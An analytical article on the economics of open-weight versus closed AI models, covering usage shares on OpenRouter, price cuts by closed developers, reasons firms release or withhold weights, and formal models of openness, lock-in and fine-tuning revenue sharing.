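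After the discount began, Luna and Terra together went from 0.7% to 7.8% of OpenRouter's tokens. Their use would probably have grown anyway, since both models were less than three weeks old when it started. But use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out on the same day as both and stayed at full price, rose by only 11%. About three quarters of Luna and Terra's gain came from other developers' models. OpenRouter groups all these competitors together, so its figures don't show how much came from open-weight models. The discount shows that a closed developer can quickly win back a lot of use by charging less.

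### New use or a rival's customers?

A new model can grow by taking customers from a competitor, replacing its predecessor or attracting work that nobody was using AI for. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) looks at how use on OpenRouter changed after three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew rapidly without a visible drop in use of any of the comparison models, including other cheap ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious effect on its competitors, although customers were mostly using a free test version with usage limits.

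Demirer and colleagues also later found that xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a very large share within a week in August 2025. Partnerships with coding apps helped, and one of the apps offered the model free. The other leading models kept growing at about the same rate as before. On Azure, by contrast, the share of firms using the two most popular earlier models fell steeply after GPT-4o arrived.

These comparisons could easily miss customers who switched. OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens a day between January and April 2025. In a market growing that fast, a developer can lose a lot of potential business without any drop in the use of its models. The three releases Fradkin studied were also all closed models, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of open-weight releases.

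Many customers can use both open-weight and closed models. Fradkin found that users of two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, divided their work among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. About half of firms on Azure used more than one model by mid-2025, but most of those sent over 90% of their tokens to a single one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. However, nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so the firms were mainly choosing among versions of GPT.

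Where customers do divide their work, open-weight models seem to get more of the easy tasks. SillyTavern, an app for chatting with fictional characters, used DeepSeek more than most other models. Role-play and translation generally went to models with fairly low scores, while programmers paid for better ones. Customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for writing text to rank well in search engines.

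### What changed in 2026

In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of them, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests on August 3, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Forkast cites a July CNBC investigation that found Chinese models processed 46% of the tokens American businesses used through OpenRouter.

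This is a large change from the 20% that Nagle and Yue found a year earlier, but it doesn't mean closed developers' business there shrank. Weekly requests to DeepSeek's models were 12.6 times as high as in September 2025. Requests to Google's models had also tripled, though Google lost the lead.

The change may also be temporary, since one popular closed release could reverse some of the gains of 2026. In one chart by Demirer and colleagues, open-weight models rose from about 25% of tokens in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as customers took up the closed model Grok Code Fast 1. The 45% peak is doubtful, however, because the same paper's introduction says the share stayed below 30%, and Nagle and Yue's figures for that summer are also below 30%.

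### Tokens, revenue and the rest of the market

Open-weight models can account for a large share of tokens but a small share of revenue because their tokens are cheaper. In 2025, they accounted for about 21% of tokens on OpenRouter, at about 16% of the average closed price. At these relative prices, open-weight models would earn about 4% of the revenue. They would earn only 19% with 60% of the tokens, and would need 86% of the tokens to earn half.

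This arithmetic probably understates the revenue share in 2026, because the best open-weight models have become more expensive. But a share of tokens overstates how much work the wordier open-weight models do. And some of the money customers spend on open-weight models goes to independent hosts, so the revenue a closed developer loses doesn't always go to another developer.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it accounts for just under 1% of spending on rented models. It served a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Azure's AI service processed in the second quarter alone. OpenRouter's figures exclude ChatGPT subscriptions, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Its customers are disproportionately young companies and app developers.

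Nagle and Yue argue that people who choose a marketplace with so many models are unusually willing to try open ones, so the rest of the market probably uses open models even less. That seems right for companies that rent their models. But a bank that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't appear in these figures, and nobody knows how many tokens such companies process.

Evidence from outside OpenRouter is sparse. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production, meaning everyday use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The survey counts people, so a developer who tries Llama once a month counts as much as one who spends thousands of dollars a day on Claude.

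No public figure seems to divide business spending in 2026 between open and closed models. The closest available evidence is a statement by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that the company's revenue from businesses grew 32% between June and July 2026. Fortune (2026) suggests that the growth came from a larger share of the market. OpenAI didn't cut its list prices until July 30, so the cuts are very unlikely to explain the growth. One month at one company is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have taken business from Anthropic or Google. Still, OpenAI grew this fast while Chinese models had nearly half of American businesses' tokens on OpenRouter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that open-weight models were already reducing closed developers' revenue.

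Both kinds of developer can grow partly because customers spend their savings on better models. Weighted by tokens used, the median model score on OpenRouter rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, on an index where the best model scored just over 0.7, while the average price customers paid stayed about the same. The journal version of the study describes firms as upgrading when prices fall, according to excerpts in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

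### Do open releases lower closed prices?

Open-weight models could also force closed developers to charge less, even without taking any of their customers. Alex Smolin, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE), and two co-authors modelled how a seller should price access to an AI model without knowing how much each customer values it. If a cheap open-weight competitor appears, the customers who value AI least switch to it and those who value AI most stay with the premium model, according to TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026). The seller does best by cutting prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between the two models.

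As a simplified example, suppose an open-weight model costs $1 per million tokens. A law firm would pay $30 more for a closed model that makes fewer mistakes, a customer support desk would pay $2 more, and a company sorting spam would pay nothing extra. The closed developer can charge the law firm up to $31 and the support desk up to $3, but it can charge the spam sorter only $1, which may not cover the developer's costs. If the support desk was paying $8 before the open-weight model arrived, the developer has to cut that price by more than half, while the law firm's price may not have to change. The developer can't ask customers which group they belong to, but it can sell several models at different prices and let them choose.

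OpenAI's price changes of July 30, 2026 look a lot like this. The launch prices come from Willison (2026) and the new ones from OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026).

| Model | Launch price per million tokens (input / output) | Price from July 30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable | $5.00 / $30.00 | $5.00 / $30.00 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model | $2.50 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $12.00 | −20% |
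| GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 | −80% |

Forkast interprets the price cuts as a defence against Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output at the time, so the cuts made Luna cheaper for any job with more than about 1.4 input tokens per output token. Most API use has a far higher ratio. In September, Friar said Luna was cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

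OpenAI gave a different reason in its announcement, that its models had become cheaper to run, and didn't mention open-weight competitors. It said it had cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20% and improved the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If those improvements are separate, together they reduce costs by about 30%, far less than 80%. OpenAI may have made other savings that it didn't quantify, or accepted a lower profit on Luna. Competition probably played some part, but closed competitors also sell cheap models, so open-weight models shouldn't get all the credit.

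Prices for the top models, by contrast, have risen. Claude Fable 5's output tokens cost twice as much as Claude Opus 5's, and the output price of Google's flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations, according to Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*. This also fits the theory, although customers are getting much better models for the higher prices.

A price cut like Luna's is unusual. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models' prices changed in only 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Hosts of an open-weight model compete with one another on price, whereas the developer of a closed model usually sets one price everywhere. For example, Amazon's cloud matched OpenAI's July cuts the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). Closed developers more often release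 a better model at the old price, which lowers the price of a given level of ability. To test whether open releases cause these reductions, a researcher would have to compare the launch prices of closed models of similar quality before and after each open release.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, asserts that each major open release triggers measurable price cuts by closed competitors, but reports no test of this claim. Du does test for a change in the overall price trend, and finds the strongest break in May 2024. DeepSeek released its open-weight V2 model that month, but OpenAI also released GPT-4o, at a much lower price than GPT-4, and the test can't separate the effects of the two releases. It also uses only 60 prices. Du searched for the date that gave the strongest result, then reported a p-value of 0.005 as though that date had been the only candidate, so the evidence for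 a break is weaker than the p-value suggests.

Du also finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for budget models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, while flagship prices show hardly any trend. This pattern matches the theory's prediction, but it may partly reflect how Du sorted the models. Du defines flagships partly by a price above $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price fell below that would tend to drop out of the category.

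The same study reports that the market became much less concentrated, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. Du's index falls from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share drops from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rises from zero to 13%. Du calls the result moderately concentrated, but the 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

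The shares are uncertain because Du had no sales data and estimated them from other indicators. In the September 2025 week that Nagle and Yue describe, DeepSeek's models earned less than 2% of the revenue of OpenRouter's ten largest developers. A drop in OpenAI's share also doesn't prove that open-weight models caused it, since Anthropic and Google were growing over the same period.

The release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 is probably the best single case, and its effect was mixed. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Eleven days later, OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $1.10. OpenAI must have built o3-mini before it saw R1, but it could still have set the price in response. A few months later, OpenAI launched its next top reasoning model, o3, at $10, about 18 times the price of R1.

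## Why do developers release weights, and why do some stop?

Most developers that release weights hope to earn money from something else, such as chips, cloud computing or advertising, or to win users who would not have paid for a closed model. They tend to withhold weights when they think they can sell the model itself. Several large developers now release the weights of some models and withhold those of others, and some have changed their policy more than once.

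Training a leading model is expensive, and open-weight models bring in little revenue directly. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. But on December 1, 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters.

### Selling something that goes with the model

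Economists call two products complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Anyone who runs an open-weight model needs chips, so free models help sell chips. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, releases its Nemotron models partly for this reason. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, an essay from March 2026, argues that no other company has such an obvious financial reason to release weights. Nvidia also learns what people who build on open models will need next.

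Amazon has a similar reason, since it rents out computers and designs its own chips. Customers can download Ergo or rent it through Amazon's Bedrock service. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that the standard version on Bedrock generates more than 400 tokens per second, and that a "Turbo" mode on Amazon's newest chips reaches 2,200. Rival hosts can copy the weights, but they can't copy the chips that make this speed possible. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it is unclear how easy Ergo will be to run elsewhere at first, because Amazon optimised it for its own hardware.

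Amazon (2026) gives another reason, which is that customers want to run a model on their own machines and train it on their own data. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that they particularly wanted one from an American provider. Both explanations can be true, because customers may be more willing to rent Ergo from Amazon if they could take the weights and run the model elsewhere.

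Alibaba earns money from hosting its Qwen models, and IBM sells consulting and software alongside its Granite models. Google and Meta can pay for models out of their advertising profits. The usual explanation for why Meta releases Llama is that a free model stops other companies from charging Meta heavily for AI or controlling its access to users. The investor Bill Gurley made a similar argument in 2011 about Android, the phone software that Google gives away to protect its search business. Interconnects doubts that this reasoning can justify spending billions of dollars on models.

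### Winning users, especially after a late start

A company can win many users by releasing the weights of one good model, without a marketing campaign or a sales team. This helps latecomers most. They also have less revenue to lose, because few customers would pay much for an unfamiliar closed model that is months behind the best.

Thinking Machines Lab, for example, already sold a service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models before it released its own, Inkling. Having its own model probably helps attract customers to that service. RedMonk lists Inkling and Nemotron as rare American exceptions among the largest and best open-weight models of 2026, which were otherwise Chinese.

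A strong release also helps Chinese startups such as Moonshot impress investors. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that these companies need to appear close to the frontier to raise money, and so focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American closed developers do. After a release, Moonshot and its competitor Z.ai can still sell coding subscriptions, which are in high demand even though anyone can download the models.

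OpenAI was already a leader when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use, but it kept its flagship models closed. The gpt-oss models are small enough to run on local hardware, so they compete mainly for customers who want to keep their data in-house. OpenAI probably lost few sales, and it gained a product for people who might otherwise have used Qwen.

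### National policy

The Chinese government treats open-weight models as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to RedMonk. Its support, which includes an $8 billion national investment fund, helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. This makes releases easier to afford but doesn't guarantee them. In November 2026 Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

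In the United States, politics has increased demand for domestic open-weight models. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models. Companies that fear a ban on Kimi have good reason to want a domestic model such as Ergo. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then published a letter arguing against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Google and OpenAI signed a day after it was published, but Anthropic did not sign.

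Foster calls developers' reasons for releasing models "strategic market openness" and links them to the contest for global leadership in AI. On this view, openness could last and even expand. But a developer that releases weights to improve its competitive position may stop once that position is strong enough.

### Holding back the best models

Meta was the company most closely associated with open weights after it released Llama 2 in 2023, but its releases slowed. It published the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model 96 days after announcing it, and never published the weights of a later model, Behemoth. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Meta launched Muse Spark in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on April 8, 2026, without weights or a technical paper. Meta described the model as "not suitable for open sourcing".

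Meta then partly reversed course. In August it announced Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that Glimmer could run on a PC with a single graphics card and that Meta was releasing the weights under a permissive licence. But in September RedMonk wrote that Meta had announced a newer version before the promised weights arrived. By December, Amazon was comparing Ergo with an open-weight model called Muse Spark Open, so Meta had evidently released something larger or newer than Llama. On Amazon's private programming tasks, Muse Spark Open scored 28, Ergo 65 and the best closed model 85.

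Alibaba has also moved both toward and away from open weights. In June 2026, Alderson observed in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that the company increasingly offered models through its API first, and sometimes only there. It later released the weights of Qwen 3.8-Max, which had been closed, in two sizes. The 27-billion-parameter version has a standard open-source licence, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter version has commercial restrictions. Alibaba then released Qwen4-Max as a closed model.

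OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba have been more willing to release the weights of small models than of their flagships. This makes commercial sense, because customers will pay the most for the flagship. Moonshot is an exception and releases its best models, though it sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights. That delay is typical of Chinese developers. American developers have often waited more than a hundred days, though Amazon released Ergo's weights at launch. RedMonk thinks developers once used the delay mainly for safety reviews and now use it mainly to make money.

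Commercial and safety reasons are hard to separate, because both favour keeping a strong model closed. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it cited the danger of spam and offensive text. It released the weights nine months later, but kept the more capable and more valuable GPT-3 closed. Anthropic says it objects to open weights mainly because outsiders can run them without safeguards. American developers may also fear distillation, although closed weights don't prevent it.

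Alderson worried that within a year most of the best open-weight developers might stop releasing their models. AI Central was more optimistic, arguing that Meta's departure mattered little because five other large developers were still publishing weights. The optimistic view has held up better so far, since Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo all came out after both articles. A harder test may come in 2027, because Interconnects predicted in May 2026 that Chinese open-weight developers could run short of funding as soon as late 2026, and that their models would fall behind three to nine months later.

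### A theory of how open to be

Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why a developer might open up, close and then open up again. In their theory, the developer chooses how much to publish and also charges for running its model. Alibaba is their main example.

The theory has three companies and two periods. In the first period, an established developer, the incumbent, sells access to its AI model. A deployer adapts the model and offers an application to users. In the second period, a competing developer, the entrant, offers its own model, and the deployer chooses between the two.

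| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The deployer's revenue per unit of use | 5 |
| w | The fee it pays the developer per unit of use | 2.5 or 0.5 |
| Q | Adaptation: the deployer's effort, which also equals the application's quality and use | Chosen by the deployer |
| c | The scale of adaptation costs | 1 |
| η | Openness: how much published weights, tools, documentation and permissions make adaptation cheaper | 0 to 1.5 |
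| k | Model-specific learning: how much experience with the incumbent's model makes it cheaper to adapt again | 0 to about 0.267 |

Q covers all costly adaptation, which Xu and colleagues call "fine-tuning". Openness is a matter of degree, so even a closed developer can be partly open by publishing good documentation.

In the first period, adaptation costs cQ₁²/(1 + η₁). Doubling the quality therefore costs four times as much, and more openness makes any given quality cheaper. The deployer's profit is

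(θ − w₁)Q₁ − cQ₁²/(1 + η₁).

One more unit of adaptation brings in θ − w₁ and adds 2cQ₁/(1 + η₁) to costs. The deployer keeps adapting until these are equal, which gives

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁)/2c.

A lower fee and more openness both lead to more adaptation.

In the second period, both developers choose the maximum openness, η̄, because there is no later competition to fear. Both also charge the low fee. The deployer's costs are then

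- cQ₂²/[(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η̄)] if it stays with the incumbent, and
- cQ₂²/[(1 + η₁)(1 + η̄)] if it switches to the entrant.

The only difference is that 1 + kQ₁ in one formula is 1 + η₁ in the other. The deployer stays if the cost of staying is no higher, which means that

kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

The left side is the benefit of what the deployer has learned about the incumbent's model. The right side is the public spillover, the help that the incumbent's published materials give to someone adapting the entrant's model. For example, DeepSeek built one of its distilled R1 models on Qwen2.5-32B, and the same fine-tuning software works with both. A company with training tools set up for Qwen could reuse much of that work with DeepSeek's model.

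Openness therefore helps the incumbent now and may hurt it later. It increases use in the first period, and with it the deployer's experience, but it also makes leaving easier. Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent's best plan is always one of three:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, publish everything and accept that the deployer will leave.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee and publish only as much as it can without losing the deployer.
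- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model more and learns more. The incumbent can then publish more than under Defend and still keep the deployer.

In the example, Harvest is the most profitable plan when k is below about 0.192, Defend when k is between there and 0.237, and Dominate when k is between 0.237 and 0.267, where the theory's range ends. Above 0.267, the deployer might stay even if the incumbent published everything.

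| Learning, k | Best plan | First-period fee | Openness | Adaptation, periods 1 and 2 | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13, then 14.06 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67, then 7.50 | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14, then 12.86 | 9.0 |

The last row shows how the condition works. With openness of 1.29 and a fee of 0.5, the deployer chooses Q₁ = 2.29 × 4.5 / 2, or about 5.14. Multiplying Q₁ by k gives 1.29, exactly enough to offset the spillover. At this k, the incumbent would earn 8.6 from Defend and 7.8 from Harvest.

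Surprisingly, openness drops steeply between the first two rows. The incumbent can't profitably keep the deployer when experience matters little, so it might as well publish everything. Once experience matters somewhat more, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, and the incumbent becomes much less open. This could describe a company like Alibaba if its customers' agents are increasingly tied to one family of models, but nobody has measured k. Xu and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing how much it costs them to adapt that model and a competitor's.

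### The openness trap

If a government requires full openness, nothing changes under Harvest, because the incumbent already publishes everything. Under Defend the rule helps, because the fee stays the same and adaptation becomes cheaper. Under Dominate the rule can backfire. The incumbent was charging a low fee only to keep the deployer for the second period. Full openness makes that impossible, so the incumbent raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5 to earn what it can in the first period.

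The table compares the incumbent's own choice at two values of k with the result of the rule, which is the same at both values. Total welfare is the three companies' profits plus the users' benefit.

| | Own choice, k = 0.25 | Own choice, k = 0.26 | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period adaptation | 5.14 | 5.42 | 3.13 |
| Second-period adaptation | 12.86 | 13.55 | 14.06 |
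| Incumbent's profit | 9.0 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Entrant's profit | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Deployer's profit | 40.5 | 42.7 | 35.5 |
| Users' benefit | 95.9 | 106.6 | 103.8 |
| Total welfare | 145.4 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

At k = 0.25, the rule reduces first-period adaptation by about two fifths, but total welfare still rises because the second-period gain is larger. The deployer is worse off, even though such a rule might be meant to help companies like it. At k = 0.26, total welfare falls, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. The incumbent already chooses openness of 1.41 out of a possible 1.5 at that point, so the rule adds little openness, and the deployer still loses its low fee.

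In this example, the trap exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, less than 4% of the range. It also requires that experience with one model be useless with any other. Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a second learning rate, which measures how much experience with the incumbent's model lowers the cost of adapting the entrant's. This makes the deployer harder for the incumbent to keep and cutting the fee less worthwhile. The trap disappears once this second rate exceeds about 0.0048, less than 2% of the k at which the trap occurs. Dominate itself disappears at about 0.018.

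Some experience with one model surely carries over to others. A company that has collected good test cases and cleaned its support transcripts can use them with any model, and the fine-tuning software LlamaFactory supports more than a hundred models. On these numbers, companies look unlikely to get locked in to one model in practice.

The trap disappears if published materials are less than two thirds as helpful for adapting the entrant's model as the basic theory assumes. It survives, but at lower values of k, if materials published in the first period also keep helping the deployer with the incumbent's own model. Small entry costs make the trap slightly wider, because the rule brings in an entrant that has to pay them. If entry costs are larger, the incumbent may limit openness to keep the entrant out and then charge the high fee in both periods. In the example, requiring openness is beneficial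 in that case.

Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. Suppose the low fee is 0.8, k is 0.185, and the government pays the deployer 0.5 per unit of use. The extra use from the subsidy makes the high fee more profitable, so the incumbent switches from Dominate to Defend. Its fee rises from 0.8 to 2.5, and the deployer pays 2.0 even after the subsidy. First-period adaptation falls from 3.43 to 2.08. This also happens only in a narrow range of k, between about 0.180 and 0.187.

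### How much depends on the assumptions?

The trap in the example arises because the theory lets the incumbent charge only two fees, one very low and one very high. Suppose it could choose any fee in the first period, while second-period fees stayed at 0.5. At k = 0.25 it would charge about 1.29, and adaptation would be 3.47 in the first period and 10.50 in the second. Requiring full openness would still raise the first-period fee to 2.5, but first-period adaptation would fall only slightly, to 3.13, and second-period adaptation would rise to 14.06. The requirement would not lower total welfare anywhere in the example's range. Other values might still produce a trap, and Xu and colleagues leave a free choice of fees to future research.

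The theory also assumes that the two AI models are equally capable. That is reasonable for two similar open-weight models, but customers often switch because a new model is better, and experience with the old one will not keep them if the difference is large. Because capability is fixed, the theory also omits the cost of developing the next model. If an openness rule reduces the incumbent's profit from 9.0 to 7.8, the theory includes that loss but not any effect on later training.

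The theoretical model has only one deployer, which considers only its current profit. A real developer sets its openness for thousands of customers, some strongly attached to its models and others ready to leave, so it can't choose the exact level needed to keep each one. Real deployers can also plan ahead. A company that expects a better offer next year can keep its prompts and tests easy to move, which would weaken the learning advantage that both Defend and Dominate rely on.

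The most doubtful assumption for open-weight models is that the deployer has to buy access from the incumbent. Xu and colleagues leave out rival hosts and customers that run the weights themselves. If the licence lets other hosts serve the same weights, the incumbent can't respond to an openness rule by charging a fee of 2.5, because the deployer would go elsewhere. If competition held the fee at 0.5, the deployer would choose first-period adaptation of 5.63, more than under Dominate at either value of k in the table. Second-period adaptation would still be 14.06, so both periods would improve and there would be no trap.

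The trap therefore applies more to rules that make closed developers publish documentation and tools, or to licences that forbid rival hosting, than to freely usable weights. A closed developer is still the only seller, so it can respond to a disclosure rule by raising its fee.

Rival hosts solve that problem by taking away much of the incumbent's income. Even if the incumbent kept every customer at a fee of 0.5, it would earn 2.8 in the first period, compared with 7.8 under Harvest. The deployer's experience wouldn't protect the incumbent either. A company that has learned to work with Qwen has a reason to stay with Qwen, but it can rent Qwen from someone other than Alibaba. A developer that depends on hosting income therefore has a reason to keep its flagship closed, delay releasing the weights or restrict their commercial use. A developer such as Nvidia has much less to fear, since rival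 hosts need chips too.

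## Who earns money when others fine-tune a model, and does the market become less concentrated?

When a company fine-tunes a freely licensed open-weight model and sells the result, the original developer usually earns nothing from the sale. The money goes to the seller and to the hosts, cloud companies and chipmakers it pays to run the model. Free weights let more companies sell AI products, but many of those products start from the same few base models.

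### Sharing the revenue from a base model

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) treats adaptation as a bargain between a developer that builds a general model and a specialist company that improves it for one field, such as law. They first agree on δ, the developer's share of the revenue. The developer then chooses the base model's quality, α₀, and the specialist chooses the improved model's quality, α₁, with each company paying its own costs.

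In the simplest version, revenue equals the final quality, α₁. The developer spends c₀α₀² to reach base quality α₀, and the specialist spends c₁(α₁ − α₀)² to raise it to α₁, so each further improvement costs more than the last. One more unit of base quality earns the developer its revenue share, δ, and adds 2c₀α₀ to its costs. The developer stops improving the model when these are equal, at α₀ = δ/(2c₀). By the same reasoning, the specialist improves the model by (1 − δ)/(2c₁).

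Suppose c₀ is 0.01 and c₁ is 0.02, so that improvements cost the specialist twice as much. With money in millions of dollars, the formulas give these results:

| Developer's share | Base quality | Specialist's improvement | Revenue | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 33% | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 58% | 28.9 | 10.6 | 39.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
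| 67% | 33.3 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0 |

A specialist that could dictate the terms would still give the developer a third of the revenue, because the payment funds a better base model. Both companies gain from raising the developer's share until it reaches a third, after which one company gains at the other's expense. They earn equal profits when the developer's share is 58%, and their combined profit is highest when it is 67%.

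If the costs are reversed, a developer that could dictate the terms would take only two thirds, leaving the specialist a reason to invest. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets other companies build iPhone apps and takes part of the revenue. A specialist that could dictate the terms would pay nothing in this case, but that result depends on the simple version's unrealistic assumption that a given improvement costs the same whether the base model is excellent or doesn't exist.

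### Contributing, free-riding and abstaining

A base model usually has many possible specialists, and they won't all respond the same way. Laufer and colleagues call a specialist a contributor if it improves the model before selling it, a free-rider if it sells the model unchanged, and an abstainer if it stays out. A host that sells access to an unmodified model is a free-rider in this sense, though it may do a lot of work to run the model well.

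Whether a specialist contributes, free-rides or abstains usually depends on whether its share of the revenue would cover its costs if it made no improvement, and whether the first small improvement would earn it more than that improvement costs. It contributes if both are true, free-rides if only the first is true, and abstains if neither is. If only the second is true, the specialist has to work out whether the best possible improvement would earn enough to cover the loss it would make on the unimproved product.

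Suppose a base model has a quality of 40 and each unit of quality again earns $1 million. The four specialists below are invented. Each has fixed costs of entering its market, such as connecting the model to customers' systems and getting regulatory approval. Improving the model's quality by x units costs bx + 0.01x², where b is roughly the cost of the first unit.

| Product | Fixed cost | b | If the developer takes 25% | If the weights are free |
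|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review | 10 | 0.25 | Contributes 25 units, earns 26.3 | Contributes 37.5 units, earns 44.1 |
| Translation | 10 | 1.20 | Free-rides, earns 20 | Free-rides, earns 30 |
| Medical records | 40 | 0.25 | Abstains | Contributes 37.5 units, earns 14.1 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 50 | 1.20 | Abstains | Abstains |

Whether the medical records company enters the market depends on the developer's share. When the developer takes 25%, the company keeps $30 million from the unimproved product, $10 million less than its fixed cost. The best improvement adds only $6.3 million of profit, so the company stays out. With free weights, the unimproved product breaks even and improving it adds $14.1 million of profit, so the company enters.

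### When nobody has to bargain

Once the weights are free to use, the specialist doesn't need the developer's agreement and keeps all the revenue. In the example, one more company enters the market, and the contract review company makes a 50% larger improvement to its product. The developer loses the $26.3 million it would have collected from contract review and translation.

Laufer and colleagues don't consider free weights, but in their formula the best choice of α₀ is zero when δ is zero, so a developer whose only income is a share of specialists' revenue wouldn't build the base model. Developers do release weights, so they must expect to gain in some other way, such as by selling chips or cloud computing. The table above holds base quality at 40, so it shows the benefit of free weights only if that other income is enough to pay for the model.

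A licence that restricts commercial use, like the one on the largest open version of Qwen 3.8-Max, can let the developer bargain again with those who fine-tune its model, but most large Chinese models have no such terms. Hugging Face counted 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026, of which 59% had an Apache 2.0 licence and 22% an MIT licence, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Both licences allow anyone to modify and sell the model. Among American models of that size, 29% used one of the two.

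Fin, which makes a customer service agent, is a clear example of a contributor. If its base model has one of these permissive licences, the original developer has no claim on Fin's revenue.

Some application companies gain from open weights without doing any training. According to Taboga, the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Such a company can keep the savings as profit or pass them on to customers, depending on how much competition it faces.

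### Why hosting is a hard business

Any company with enough chips can host a permissively licensed model, so competition keeps a host's price close to its costs.

Those costs depend heavily on how busy its machines are. Suppose a host rents a server for $40 an hour and the server can produce 20 million tokens in that time. Each million tokens costs $2 at full capacity and $8 at a quarter of capacity. If competition holds the price at $3, the host needs to keep the server two thirds full just to pay the rent.

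Large hosts have an advantage because customers in different industries and time zones need computing power at different hours, which keeps the hosts' machines busy. Companies that own something scarce also have an advantage. Amazon, for example, has its own chips, while a small host may have to rent machines from a competitor. Open weights make it easy to start a hosting business, but they don't ensure that many hosts survive.

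A chip shortage can change this for a while. When Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, a host with spare machines could have charged more. Much of the gain may still go to chip suppliers.

### How share prices moved after two Chinese releases

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 to look for signs of who gains and loses. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, but prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after outsiders had tried the model. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026, and prices reacted almost immediately.

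| | After DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | After Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
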